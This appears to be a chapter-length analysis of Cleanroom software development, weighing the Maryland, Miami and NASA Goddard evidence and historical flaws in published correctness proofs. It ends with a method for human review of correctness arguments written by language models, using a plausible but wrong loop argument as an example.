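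Some of Cleanroom's ideas may still be usable without the whole method. Prechelt described it to students as primarily a "No defects!" attitude. Many teams lack precise specifications, but he thought that wherever teams have them, they could combine Cleanroom with agile development, building software in short cycles and revising their plans often.

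## What the Maryland experiment and the NASA projects measured

IBM's comparisons lacked a control group. Researchers at two universities added one by having student teams write the same program, some using Cleanroom and some not. NASA's Goddard center tried the method on working satellite software and could compare the results with years of records from its ordinary projects. But neither the students nor the developers on NASA's first project checked their code by working through correctness conditions, so their results are better evidence about careful reading and the ban on running code than about functional verification.

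### Two classes, a year apart

Selby, Basili and Baker (1986), in *Cleanroom Software Development: An Empirical Evaluation*, compared 15 student teams at the University of Maryland, nearly all with three members. Each team had six weeks to write an electronic mail system in Simpl-T, a language chosen because few students would know it well. The finished programs had between 800 and 2,300 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom. They could check their syntax but not run their programs, so they relied on code reading, walkthroughs and inspections. The other five teams could run and debug their programs as they liked, but still spent about 39 percent of their checking time on reviews.

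Both groups handed in working versions every week or two. Selby tested each version with random cases based on how eleven experienced people used the university's own mail system. He then told the team which cases passed and which failed. Each final version went through 50 simulated user sessions.

The researchers did not assign teams to the two methods at random. All ten Cleanroom teams took the course in fall 1982, and all five control teams took it in fall 1983. Selby and colleagues separated the groups because people who know they are trying something new may work harder. Students would have less reason to see themselves as competing if everyone in their class used Cleanroom and there was no earlier group to beat. Green and colleagues also wrote that the groups came from two classes, but they called the classes graduate-level, although the students included undergraduates.

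This was a reasonable precaution, but it means the experiment compares one class with another, and anything else that changed between the two years could have caused the difference. Selby and colleagues argued that any bias favored the 1983 class, which learned modular design earlier in the course and was taught by Baker when he was giving the course for the second time. The two classes had similar grades and experience. Selby must have known from the year which method each team had used, and scoring the programs involved some judgment. Baker was also one of the IBM managers who later taught Cleanroom at NASA, so the study was not fully independent of the method's promoters.

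### What the Maryland teams delivered

In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the same direction, if the method made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| Average per team | Cleanroom | Control | p | p without the one-person team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Sessions passed, leaving out repeated failures | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
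| Sessions passed, counting repeated failures | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Versions delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Hours connected to the computer | 41.0 | 71.3 | 0.089 | 0.012 |

The Cleanroom teams did better on every measure of quality, but none of the differences is statistically significant by the usual standard. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't allow for Cleanroom making programs worse. A two-sided test would roughly double each p-value.

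The last column matters because one of the five control teams was a single experienced programmer, left over when the class was divided into threes. This person's program was among the weakest, but it would be unfair to blame ordinary methods for what one person could not finish in six weeks. In the 1985 version of their report, Selby and colleagues had already recalculated the results without this program, and the evidence that Cleanroom improved quality became much weaker.

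Selby and colleagues also compared only the best 60 percent of teams from each group, which lowered the p-values to 0.045 for functions delivered and 0.034 for sessions passed. But they picked those teams by their results, so the comparison adds little evidence.

The row that counts repeats is closer to what users would experience, because a repeated failure disrupts a session each time it occurs. The gap is wider in that row, but the teams also varied more. Even the Cleanroom systems failed in about one session in five, which is far too often for a real mail system.

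Cleanroom's clearest advantage was in meeting deadlines. All ten Cleanroom teams made every planned delivery, while only two of the five control teams did. Selby and colleagues saw this as a sign of discipline. Cleanroom teams may also have delivered on schedule because they could only learn how their programs ran by delivering them. Control teams could run their own programs at any time, and some may have held back versions they knew were broken.

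The researchers didn't record how many hours the students worked. The Cleanroom teams used less computer time, but they may have spent many more hours at their desks, and that alone could explain why they finished more of the system.

Of the 27 Cleanroom students who answered, 22 (81 percent) said they would choose the method again as programmers for at least some projects, but only four would choose it for all projects. Selby and colleagues acknowledged that some students may have wanted to please their instructors. Of 28 students, 24 missed running their programs at least somewhat, and a few felt that random testing had not fully tested their work.

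The Cleanroom teams that passed more test sessions tended to use fewer loops and more procedure calls. This fits the advice to write code that is easy to check, since a reviewer must answer more questions to verify a loop than any other structure. But Selby and colleagues calculated many such correlations from only ten teams, and a few would probably look strong by chance.

### The repeat at Miami University

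James Kiper repeated the experiment at Miami University in Ohio in 1988, and Oruganti (1992) analyzed the data in *Experimental Evaluation of the Cleanroom Software Development Method*. Thirty students in one class formed ten teams, five for each method, and wrote nearly the same mail system in Ada. This time the control teams did better. They delivered 80.6 percent of the required functions, against 64.4 percent for the Cleanroom teams. Excluding repeated failures, they passed 91.2 percent of test sessions, against 74.4 percent. These differences could easily be due to chance too, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.32 (two-sided here).

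The Miami study was better designed in one respect, because the person who scored the programs didn't know which method each team had used. It was otherwise a poor test of Cleanroom. The students had no training in reviewing code without running it, and they were learning Ada and object-oriented design (organizing programs around data) at the same time. The control teams averaged 4.9 months of professional experience and the Cleanroom teams 3.6, compared with about 19 months at Maryland. Oruganti warned readers not to conclude that Cleanroom was ineffective.

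The students' comments suggest a more specific reason for the result, which is that a ban on running code does the most harm to people who don't yet know what their language and its libraries do. Many Cleanroom students struggled to work out how Ada's standard packages for reading and writing files behaved. Six of the 12 who answered said their unfamiliarity with Ada had slowed them substantially or made the project nearly impossible. In the control teams, seven of eight said it had slowed them only a little, presumably because they could run code to see what it did.

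Averaging the gaps in the two studies, with a third more weight for Maryland because it had more teams, puts Cleanroom about 6 percentage points ahead on functions delivered and almost exactly level on sessions passed. This is too little data to settle anything, but it shows no sign of the tenfold improvement that IBM's comparisons suggested. It also isn't evidence against correctness arguments because, as Oruganti noted, the teams at both universities reviewed code without any rigorous proofs.

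### NASA's first project

Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory is a partnership between NASA, the University of Maryland and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. It tests programming methods on real flight projects and measures the results. Its first Cleanroom project was the part of the Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite's ground software that works out which way the spacecraft is pointing. Work began in January 1988, and system testing ended two years later. The finished software had about 34,000 lines of code, mainly in Fortran, and the team wrote about 31,000 of them with Cleanroom.

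Four developers started the project, and three continued after one left NASA. There were two testers, and briefly three. Nobody on the team had worked on this kind of program before. They all had other projects that used ordinary methods, so they sometimes switched methods within a day. But they had more help than most newcomers. Basili and two IBM managers taught them for a week, and an observer from Maryland who knew IBM's version of the method spent 10 to 15 hours a week with them.

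After the course, two project members were skeptical, two were cautiously confident and two were confident. Some developers lost confidence during early design, when they couldn't build the state machines that IBM's method required and the rules for later steps were still changing. By the end, everyone said they would use Cleanroom again.

*Software Process Improvement in the NASA Software Engineering Laboratory* (McGarry, Pajerski and colleagues, 1994) compares how Cleanroom and ordinary projects divided their time. Its Cleanroom figures appear to describe the first project, because the share of time spent running tests and fixing faults matches the share Green and colleagues reported.

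| Activity | Usual share of effort | Cleanroom |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 23% | 33% |
| Writing and reading code | 21% | 18% |
| Testing | 30% | 27% |
| Other, such as meetings and training | 26% | 22% |

Cleanroom developers spent 48 percent of their coding time writing and 52 percent reading, compared with 85 and 15 percent on ordinary projects. Reading rose from about 3 percent of all effort to about 9 percent, and design's share rose by 10 percentage points. Testing's share fell by only three points, although saving test time was supposed to be one of the method's main benefits.

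### Where the team found its faults

| Activity | Faults found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews | 542 | 32% |
| Code reading | 883 | 53% |
| First compilation | 74 | 4.5% |
| Testing | 175 | 10.5% |

Green and colleagues estimated the number of faults found in design reviews from a sample of the designs, and counted those found at other stages. The team found 85 percent of all these faults before anyone compiled the code, including design faults it corrected before there was any code to read. Code readers found 883 of the 1,132 faults eventually found in the code, or 78 percent. That percentage is approximate, since testing may have missed some faults and later changes may have introduced others.

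Reading worked much better for some kinds of fault than for others. The counts below are estimates from the rounded percentages that Green and colleagues published.

| Type of fault | Found by reading | Found by testing | Share found by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data | 168 | 9 | 95% |
| Using data | 283 | 40 | 88% |
| Calculations | 79 | 19 | 81% |
| Order of steps | 71 | 21 | 77% |
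| Connections between modules | 150 | 60 | 71% |
| Starting values | 44 | 21 | 68% |

A reader can often spot a wrongly declared variable from the text of one module. But the reader may have to look at code elsewhere to judge whether a call passes the right data or whether a variable starts with the right value. Faults in the connections between modules made up about a third of the faults found in testing.

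### Reading in order and reading for function

Goddard's developers read code in the order of the text instead of using functional verification. NASA and Maryland called reading by function "stepwise abstraction", in which the reader works out what small pieces of code compute and combines them into larger ones. Basili gave the developers a presentation on it, but they had no time to become good at it, and people at Goddard were used to reading in order.

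The readers removed most of the faults without checking the correctness conditions, so the project supports careful reading before execution much more than it supports correctness arguments. They might have done better by checking the conditions, particularly with connections between modules, because they would have had to compare each call with a description of the module it called. Green and colleagues thought reading by stepwise abstraction might be more effective once people had the skill, but their project couldn't test this.

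A separate experiment provides better evidence for reading by function. The laboratory gave 32 programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation three small programs containing 28 faults in total. Each programmer read the code of one program, tested another against its specification, and tested the third with cases chosen to run particular statements. McGarry and colleagues reported that the programmers found the most faults, and the most per hour, by reading. An earlier trial with 42 students also had positive results. Selby and colleagues cited this research as support for stepwise abstraction in particular.

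Because every programmer used all three techniques, differences in skill between groups can't explain the result. The experiment gives a good reason to read code as well as test it, although the programs had only 48 to 144 executable statements. No group read the code line by line, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading for function finds more faults than line-by-line reading does.

The ban on testing may have helped in a different way, by making people read more carefully. In a talk summarized in NASA's *Proceedings of the Eighteenth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1993), Basili said the laboratory had learned from experience that code reading is more effective when no testing follows. This is plausible, since a reader who expects unit tests to catch the mistakes has less reason to concentrate. It is also the best argument for the ban to come out of NASA's work, and it doesn't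 depend on correctness conditions. A manager might get the same effect by telling readers that someone will count the faults they miss.

### Errors and productivity

Testers found 3.3 errors per KSLOC in the first Cleanroom project, compared with the usual 6. Green and colleagues thought this understated the improvement, because the laboratory did not normally track errors that programmers found in unit testing. In the Cleanroom code, any such errors were left for the testers to find and count. This bias works against Cleanroom, which makes NASA's comparison more convincing than IBM's comparisons with ordinary code before unit testing.

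The usual figure is uncertain, however, because it depends on the baseline. At the 1993 workshop, Frank McGarry of Goddard put the laboratory's error rate in the mid-1980s at 4.5 errors per KSLOC. Against that baseline, Cleanroom would have reduced the rate by about a quarter instead of nearly half. The two baselines may cover different projects or treat reused code differently.

Accounts of the first Cleanroom project also disagree about its error rate. Some give 2.7 errors per thousand lines and others 4.5. Green and colleagues' data give 3.3 errors per thousand lines in 31,000 lines, or about 102 errors. Dividing those errors by all 34,000 lines, including the displays that the team built without Cleanroom, gives 3.0. Counting individual faults instead of recorded corrections gives 5.6. The date of the count also matters, because Green and colleagues published in March 1990, as acceptance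 testing was beginning, and said they would adjust the figures when it finished. The 2.7 most likely comes from an earlier count or a larger number of lines, and the 4.5 from a later or broader count. McGarry's 4.5 is a different figure that describes the whole laboratory.

The team wrote 4.9 lines per hour, almost 70 percent more than the usual 2.9. But this program, like Redwing, grew larger than planned. The managers had expected about 22,000 lines, and the finished system had 34,000. At 4.9 lines per hour, the 31,000 Cleanroom lines took roughly 6,300 hours. If the team had needed the same time to write only the expected 22,000 lines, the rate would have been 3.5. Goddard's other projects may also have exceeded their estimates, so this doesn't rule out a gain, but it does make 70 percent look doubtful.

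The Cleanroom code also had fuller comments, as it did at Maryland. If the laboratory counted comment lines, the extra comments would have raised the team's apparent productivity and lowered its errors per line. Useful comments have value, but adding them doesn't mean the team wrote the same program faster or with fewer mistakes.

### The later projects

The laboratory started two more projects after the first. McGarry and colleagues reported that the smaller one, developed by NASA staff, was very successful, while the larger one, developed by a contractor, was "not so successful". The second project started about 26 months after the first training course, which gives some idea of how slowly an organization can adopt the method. A fourth project was under way at the end of 1994, and the laboratory wanted its results before it would accept Cleanroom for routine use.

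McGarry and colleagues concluded that, across the projects, defect rates had improved but productivity had stayed about the same. The first project's large gain in productivity therefore did not last. Linger's 1993 table implies an average of a little over 4 errors per KLOC for NASA's Cleanroom projects as a group. That is better than 6, but only slightly better than the laboratory's usual rate if that rate was really 4.5.

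Basili and Green's *Software process evolution at the SEL* (1994) presents the laboratory's work on reducing defects as part of a long cycle of trying processes, measuring their effects on products and people, and adapting them. This approach was more modest than IBM's, in that the laboratory could keep the useful parts of Cleanroom, such as more reading, without deciding whether the whole method was right.

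### Scale, training and motivation

McGarry and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contractor's project had trouble because it was larger or because its developers lacked training and motivation. The successful small project differed from it in both size and who employed the developers, so comparing the two doesn't separate these explanations. To do that, the laboratory would have needed a large project with its own staff or a small one with the contractor's staff.

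System size could well matter for teams that rely on reading. A larger system has more connections between modules, and faults in those connections were among the ones Goddard's readers missed most often. More people also have to agree on what each module does. The first project's developers weren't using the correctness conditions, so Linger's claim that those conditions work at any scale doesn't settle whether size matters.

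The case for training is at least as strong. The Miami students had no training in code review and did worse than their classmates. The first NASA team spent only 4 percent of its hours on training, but it also had an observer on hand for more than a day each week. Everyone could get answers quickly because the team had only three or four developers. On a project with 20 developers, the same observer would have had far less time for each one.

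Motivation is harder to judge. The first team knew that researchers were studying them, and several of their colleagues and teachers hoped the method would work. Developers on a contractor's project may have seen the method as the customer's idea. Yet a third of the first team was skeptical after the course, and the project still went well, so initial enthusiasm doesn't seem essential. Seeing the method succeed may matter more, since the early doubters changed their minds once they saw results.

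These explanations may also be connected, because a large project needs to train more people, and poorly trained people are less likely to believe in what they are doing. If so, a company could use Cleanroom on a large project, but it would have to pay for coaching in proportion to the number of developers.

### Independent testers without the ban

NASA also tried independent testing, which kept Cleanroom's separation of developers and testers but allowed unit tests. Developers tested their own modules and put them together, and a separate team then tested the whole system. At the 1993 workshop, Rose Pajerski of Goddard compared independent testing with the laboratory's standard process, Cleanroom, and a process that added an outside team to check the work. The comparison covered 34 projects over 15 years. According to NASA's summary of the talk, preliminary results showed fewer errors per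 thousand source lines of code with independent testing than with either Cleanroom or the standard process.

This suggests that a project with independent testers might get low error counts even if its developers run their own code. But the comparison favors independent testing in two ways. The laboratory began counting errors after unit testing, so Cleanroom's count again included the kinds of errors that other developers had removed before counting began. Projects that reused a lot of old code also had far fewer errors, and average reuse at the laboratory rose from 20 to 79 percent between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. If the projects with independent testers were mostly recent, they may have had fewer errors mainly because they contained less new code.

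## How accepted correctness arguments turn out to be wrong

Goddard's developers read their code carefully but did not argue step by step that it was correct. Programmers who published such arguments also made mistakes, and a few of those mistakes lasted for decades. An argument can fail because a step is wrong, a case is missing, an assumption about the machine is false, or the specification doesn't describe what people wanted. Many of the best-documented failures are in short programs that experts wrote to show how well reasoning about code works.

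### Naur's text formatter

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a program of about 25 lines with an informal argument that it was correct. The program takes a text whose words are separated by blanks or new-line characters and rearranges it into lines. Lines may break only between words, each line should hold as many words as possible, and no line may exceed a given length.

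Naur's program collects each word in a buffer. When it reads a blank or new-line character, it prints a blank and then the word if both fit on the current line. Otherwise it starts a new line and prints the word there. Suppose lines can hold five characters and the text is "to be or", with nothing after the final r. The output should be "to be" on one line and "or" on the next. The program prints a blank before "to", which leaves too little room for "be", so "be" goes on the second line. It never prints "or", because it prints a word only after reading the blank or new-line character that follows. It also has no instruction to stop at the end of the text.

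Burt Leavenworth pointed out the extra blank in a review in 1970. Ralph London found three more faults in 1971, corrected the program and gave a more formal proof. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found another three that London had missed, for a total of seven.

Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976), in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, explained how the arguments had gone wrong. Naur had asserted that the character before the word in the buffer was always a blank or a new line that the program had not yet printed. This is true of every word except the first, which usually has nothing before it. London proved that the buffer held only parts of words and that the words the program printed came out properly, but not that the program printed every word. Both proven statements could be true even though London's version stopped when it ran out of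 characters and left the last word in the buffer.

The specification was also unclear, for example about two blanks in a row. Goodenough and Gerhart carefully wrote a longer one, but Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, found ambiguities and an apparent contradiction in it. Their specification required the output to match the input up to the point of any error, which could mean the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) also had to publish a correction to a program in their paper after a reader noticed a missing "begin" and a stray semicolon.

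### Wrong steps and missing cases

Gerhart and Yelowitz described a dozen such problems in articles and books, several written by leading advocates of structured programming. They found these in their ordinary reading and didn't count the correct programs they read, so we can't use their survey to estimate how often published arguments fail.

Some errors were slips in a single step. One program by Niklaus Wirth, designer of Pascal, was meant to check whether two sequences differed. Its loop should have stopped at the first difference, but a misplaced "not" made it stop at the first match. Given the sequences (3, 2) and (1, 2), it compared the last items first, found a 2 in both, and treated the sequences as equal.

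Another program found prime numbers by crossing out the multiples of each prime. It stored the numbers from 2 upwards in positions starting at 0. A routine that should have returned the smallest remaining number returned its position instead, so the program tried to cross out multiples of 0 and never finished. The author, William Wulf, had argued separately that the general method was right and that the program stored its data properly, but had not carefully checked that the two worked together.

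An argument can also be wrong when the program is right. One published program kept multiplying a matrix (a table of numbers) until its largest element reached a limit. A variable that should have held the largest element of the current matrix instead held the largest element of any matrix so far. The proof did not account for this, but the program still stopped at the right time, because any earlier matrix that reached the limit would already have stopped it. No test of the output could reveal the mistake, but it would matter if a maintainer later relied on the variable for something else.

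TimSort shows how people can write down the right condition and still miss a case. Tim Peters designed this sorting method for Python in 2002, and Java later adopted it. It divides a list into sorted runs, keeps their lengths on a stack, and merges runs as it goes. Its stated invariant was that each length is greater than the next, and also greater than the sum of the next two. Programmers used this invariant to work out how much space the stack needed.

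After adding a run, the program checked the invariant only near the top of the stack. Suppose the runs on the stack have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, which satisfy the invariant, and the next run has length 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20.

| Step | Lengths on the stack | Does the invariant hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 120, 80, 25, 20 | yes |
| Add a run of 30 | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | no, so merge |
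| Merge 25 and 20 | 120, 80, 45, 30 | no, because 120 < 80 + 45 |

The program now checks that 80 is more than 45 + 30 and that 45 is more than 30, then stops without checking the 120. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues found this error while trying to verify Java's version with a proof tool. They built an array of about 67 million items that made Java's sort run out of stack space and crash. Java's maintainers enlarged the stack instead of adding the missing check, relying on a new calculation of how much stack space the sort could need. In 2018 Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed that this calculation was also wrong.

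### Assumptions about the machine

One example that Gerhart and Yelowitz collected came from a textbook section arguing that careful reasoning is a better guide than extensive testing. The program searches a table of N items and continues while "I is at most N, and item I is not the one we want". If the item is absent, I eventually reaches N + 1 and the first half of the condition becomes false, which should end the search. But the program is written in PL/I, which does not guarantee that the second half will be skipped. When Gerhart and Yelowitz tried the program on an IBM mainframe, all but one of the compilers produced code that looked up item N + 1, which does not exist.

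Binary search is a more famous case. It finds an item in a sorted array by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. The usual line for finding the middle is

    mid := (low + high) / 2

with any fraction dropped. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this line was wrong in a program that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in the book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch had once attended Bentley's lecture on how easily programmers get binary search wrong, and had put the same line into Java's standard library.

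A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Java wraps larger sums round by subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. If low is 1,000,000,000 and high is 1,200,000,000, then

    true sum      =  2,200,000,000
    stored sum    =  2,200,000,000 − 4,294,967,296  =  −2,094,967,296
    computed mid  =  −1,047,483,648
    correct mid   =   1,100,000,000

The program then looks for an item at a negative position and fails. Programmers can avoid this by writing low + (high − low) / 2, one of the replacements listed in *A Survey of Binary Search*. With this formula, the largest intermediate value here is 1,100,000,000.

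The sum overflows only if the array has more than 2³⁰ items, or about 1.07 billion. No ordinary computer of the 1980s could hold such an array, so Bentley's conclusion was true for the machines of the time. It became false as memory grew, although the program and the proof stayed the same. A reviewer who checks the correctness conditions using ordinary whole numbers will approve the line that computes the midpoint, because the midpoint of two whole numbers lies between them.

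### Specifications that allow the wrong program

Several sorting specifications in Gerhart and Yelowitz's survey required only that the final list be in order. A program that sets every item to 0 meets such a specification. The specification also has to require that the final list contain the same items as the original. Gerhart and Yelowitz listed a 1975 paper by Mills, *How to Write Correct Programs and Know It*, among the works whose specifications for sorting or searching had gaps of this kind.

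Gerhart had made a similar mistake in a doctoral thesis. She defined a magic square as a square of numbers whose rows, columns and main diagonals have equal sums, but omitted the requirement that the numbers be those from 1 to N². A professor later set the problem with the same omission, and one student submitted a program that filled the square with zeros.

The programs in the survey did sort lists and make magic squares, so the gaps in their specifications did no harm. But such a gap can hide a fault in the code. One verified program was supposed to set J to 0 for a prime number and 1 for any other. Its formal specification restricted what could be true when J was 0 and when J was 1, but didn't require J to be either. A program that always set J to 2 would have satisfied it.

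### The argument that nobody reads program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs would never do for programs what they do for mathematics. Some of the many theorems that mathematicians publish turn out to be false. According to the paper, mathematicians come to trust a theorem when others find it interesting enough to explain to colleagues, prove in other ways and use in their own work. Somebody doing so will probably find any error it contains.

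De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs are too long and dull to attract readers. Even a small program can need dozens of pages of proof, and "Nobody is ever going to read it." Real programs also change constantly, and they saw no reason to expect that a proof would still hold after a one-line change. Someone must also translate informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. They were mainly criticizing formal proof, but their point about readers applies to any correctness argument.

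The journal printed the replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepted that mathematicians are fallible but wanted programmers to meet the same standard. The journal's rules for publishing programs, printed in the same issue as the original article, covered indentation and comments but didn't require authors to show that a program was correct. Lamport proposed that authors should have to convince readers that their programs were correct, as mathematicians do with their proofs. This seems the best reply, because if programs lack critical readers, one remedy is to provide them. In a later comment on the *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport added that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but had contrasted practical engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters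 held.

W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the point about change by arguing that a program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. Someone who corrects one subroutine can keep the other proofs as long as that subroutine's specification stays the same. Cleanroom's intended functions work the same way, so although a one-line change can still wreck a program's behavior, reviewers don't have to start over.

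Maurer also argued that people do discuss program proofs. A colleague had been unable to show that an 11-line sorting program always ended, because its position in the list, I, moved both up and down. Maurer thought of the answer a mile down the highway and drove back to explain it. If U is the number of pairs in the wrong order, 2U − I + 99 falls on every pass and never goes below zero, so the program must end. De Millo and colleagues replied that this proved their point. They said people enjoy thinking about a compact sorting program, but doubted that anyone would do the same for a report writer buried in an accounting package. Maurer himself put the price of proving a two-page check-writing program at about $10,000.

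Hoare (1996), whose rules for assertions universities usually teach, reviewed how the industry had achieved reliable software. He credited mainly design reviews, targeted tests, the correction of errors in widely used products, and deliberate over-engineering, and found that proof had played only a small direct part in large programs. This supports De Millo and colleagues' prediction about formal proof. It also supports having people read designs critically, and a correctness argument gives them more to read.

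### What a team review can replace

A Cleanroom team's job includes reading dull programs. The team also has a practical reason to ask for simpler code, since every member has to follow the correctness argument. In these respects, Cleanroom supplies the readers that De Millo and colleagues thought were missing, before the program is in use.

A review of a correctness argument provides only part of the checking that mathematicians do for one another. A few colleagues check the argument once, usually from the author's explanation. They seldom find a second proof, and nobody outside the project builds on their conclusions. Naur's 25-line program had an expert author, and its expert readers were strangers with no reason to accept his view of the problem, but it still took about six years to find the seven known faults.

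Assigned reviewers may not read critically either. Gerhart and Yelowitz noted that many of the faulty programs had passed supposedly rigorous review before publication. They thought a proof's ability to convince someone was meaningful only if that person was critical and trained to notice failures.

Running a program is probably the closest equivalent to mathematicians using one another's theorems. People who run a program supply cases its author didn't choose, which can expose errors. Cleanroom's independent testers therefore provide an important part of the social process, and a team that reviewed code without testing it would give it much less scrutiny than a successful theorem gets.

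### Are the remaining errors easy to find?

In 1987, Mills and colleagues claimed that errors left after verification are much easier to find in statistical testing than errors left after debugging. If so, Cleanroom's two stages suit each other well, because the testers are good at finding the errors that reviewers miss.

Errors that survive a review are plausibly easier to find by running the program than errors that survive debugging. Debugging removes the errors that show up in simple runs, so those that remain tend to involve unusual combinations of events. A reviewer is as likely to overlook a simple slip as one that matters only in rare conditions, and a simple slip will probably cause an early failure.

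The evidence came from the early project that mixed verified and debugged code. Besides the fivefold saving in correction time, Mills and colleagues reported that developers of the verified parts needed debugging to isolate a fault in less than 0.1 percent of cases. A single case would be less than 0.1 percent only if there were more than 1,000 corrections, so this presumably means that they never or almost never needed debugging. But both figures measure how hard it was to diagnose and fix errors that had already caused failures. They give little evidence of how long the errors took to appear, and none about errors that never appeared.

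The historical cases give mixed support.

| Fault | Kind of failure | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank before the formatter's first word | wrong step | almost any run |
| Formatter's missing last word | missing case | a text with no blank or new line at the end |
| Prime program that never finishes | wrong step | the first run |
| Table search that goes past the end | assumption about the machine | a search for an absent item |
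| TimSort's overflowing stack | missing case | a specially arranged array of about 67 million items |
| Binary search's overflowing sum | assumption about the machine | an array of more than 1.07 billion items |

Mills would predict the first four. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that ordinary tests or hand simulation would have caught most of the errors in the programs they called "proved". But these programs were mainly teaching examples that few people had run, so it isn't surprising that they still contained errors that were easy to catch.

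The faults in the two sorting and searching routines count against any general claim that errors in accepted arguments are easy to find. Millions of people ran these routines for years without noticing the faults, and a few thousand random tests would almost certainly have missed them. But programmers had also tested both routines, so the faults don't show that verification leaves errors that are harder to find than those left by debugging. Mills's comparison could still be right on average. To test it, a company would have to randomly assign parts of a product to verification or debugging, then record how much use it took to expose each error.

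Errors like the midpoint overflow are the most worrying for Cleanroom because reviewers and testers can miss them for related reasons. Reviewers don't notice the overflow because everyone on the team thinks of the numbers as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Testers sample from expected use, which includes no arrays big enough to cause the overflow until customers start using them.

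### Structured proofs, stated assumptions and test runs

Lamport later proposed a way of writing proofs that makes errors harder to overlook. In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), each step has a number and its own proof, made up of smaller numbered steps. At the lowest level, the author has to name the earlier steps and assumptions that justify each statement. Readers can follow the top level first and go down wherever they have doubts. Part of a structured proof for binary search might look like this:

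    1. The computed mid lies between low and high.
       1.1  low + high is at most 2,147,483,647.
            Because: the array has at most 2³⁰ items.
       1.2  The stored sum equals low + high.
            Because: 1.1.
       1.3  Half the stored sum, rounded down, lies between low and high.
            Because: 1.2, and low is at most high.

Lamport's example was a half-page proof in a respected mathematics textbook. He had discovered years earlier that it was wrong, but when he reread it, he could see no error. He found the error again within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in structured form. Researchers using a theorem prover also found major flaws in a proof about synchronizing clocks that Lamport had written and published with a colleague.

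This format would have helped with Naur's formatter, because the author would have had to justify the claim about the preceding character for the first word. It helps less when nobody thinks of the missing statement. For example, an author who has never considered overflow may go straight to step 1.3 and cite only that low is at most high. Writing out every proof in this much detail would take far too long for most code, so teams could reserve it for loops and arithmetic in important components.

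Teams can address some assumptions with a standard list. For each component, the author would state the largest number and longest input it allows, what happens when the input is empty, and whether the language evaluates both halves of a condition. Reviewers would then check that callers stay within those limits. The list won't cover every assumption, but the team can add each one that causes a failure.

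Gerhart and Yelowitz suggested checking a specification by looking for the shortest absurd program that satisfies it. For example, a program that fills the list with zeros satisfies "the final list is in order." They also recommended asking someone new to the problem to check the specification, since that person won't fill the gaps from memory.

Running the program is the most useful independent check, because the result doesn't depend on what the reviewers believe the code does. London advised people to be fairly confident in a program, perhaps from ordinary testing, before trying to prove it correct. Cleanroom reverses this order to make the review more careful, but the testers can still run awkward cases afterwards. For the formatter, these would include an empty text, a single word and a text with no final blank.

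Testers can also expose rare errors by running a program with smaller numbers. If binary search uses 8-bit numbers, which go up to 127, its overflow error appears in an array of 100 items instead of a billion. When low is 60 and high is 99, their sum of 159 wraps round to −97. Similarly, a TimSort test could use short runs and check the whole invariant after every merge, instead of waiting for the stack to overflow.

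*Bentley Overflow Bug* (2006) quotes Bloch's conclusion that careful design, testing, formal methods and code review are all valuable but none is enough alone. When a test fails, the team should find the false step in its correctness argument as well as the fault in the code. If reviewers approved one midpoint calculation because they forgot about overflow, they have probably approved other sums for the same reason.

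## Reviewing correctness arguments written by AI

Language models can write a program and an argument that it is correct within minutes. They can also write the intended functions that programmers often leave out. A team could therefore have a model prepare the material for a Cleanroom review and spend its own time checking it. But a model's argument can contain the same kinds of mistakes as Naur's, and it usually reads well whether or not it is right.

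### How a team could do it

People should write the specification, or approve one that a model has drafted, before they see any code, because a gap in a specification is harder to notice once a program has filled it.

The model then supplies the code with an intended function beside each piece, an answer to every correctness condition, and a list of assumptions about outside code and the size of numbers. Each answer must include a reason that a reviewer can check.

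Reviewers start at the top and check whether the intended functions together do what the specification requires, because a model that writes intended functions after the code can copy the code's mistakes into them. Suppose a text formatter never prints the last word, and the model describes the formatter's function as "print every word that has a blank after it". The code fits that description, so reviewers will find the fault only by comparing the description with the specification.

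Next, reviewers decide for themselves whether each condition holds before reading the model's answer. Where the answers differ, they look for starting data that would make the condition false. If they find some, the model revises the program for another review. If they can't follow the argument, they ask for a simpler program, which is much easier to ask of a model than of a colleague. Independent testers still run the program afterwards.

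Nobody seems to have published a trial of this whole procedure, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts.

### A convincing answer that is wrong

Suppose a team asks for a routine that deletes the negative numbers from a list, and a model supplies this one:

    [delete every negative number from the list, keeping the others in order]
       i := 1
       [delete every negative number from position i onward]
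       while i ≤ length of the list do
          if item i is negative then delete item i
          i := i + 1

For the loop's middle condition, reviewers ask whether one pass followed by the loop's intended function has the same effect as the intended function alone. An AI-generated answer might read: "Yes. If item i is negative, the pass deletes it; otherwise, the pass leaves it in place. Either way, item i is settled. The loop then moves to the next item, and the intended function deletes any negative numbers from there onward."

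A reviewer reading for general sense could easily agree. The reviewer can find the mistake by asking where the next item is after a deletion. It has moved up into position i, so increasing i skips it.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the pass | 3, −1, −4, 2 with i = 2 |
| After the pass | 3, −4, 2 with i = 3 |
| After the pass and then the intended function | 3, −4, 2 |
| After the intended function alone | 3, 2 |

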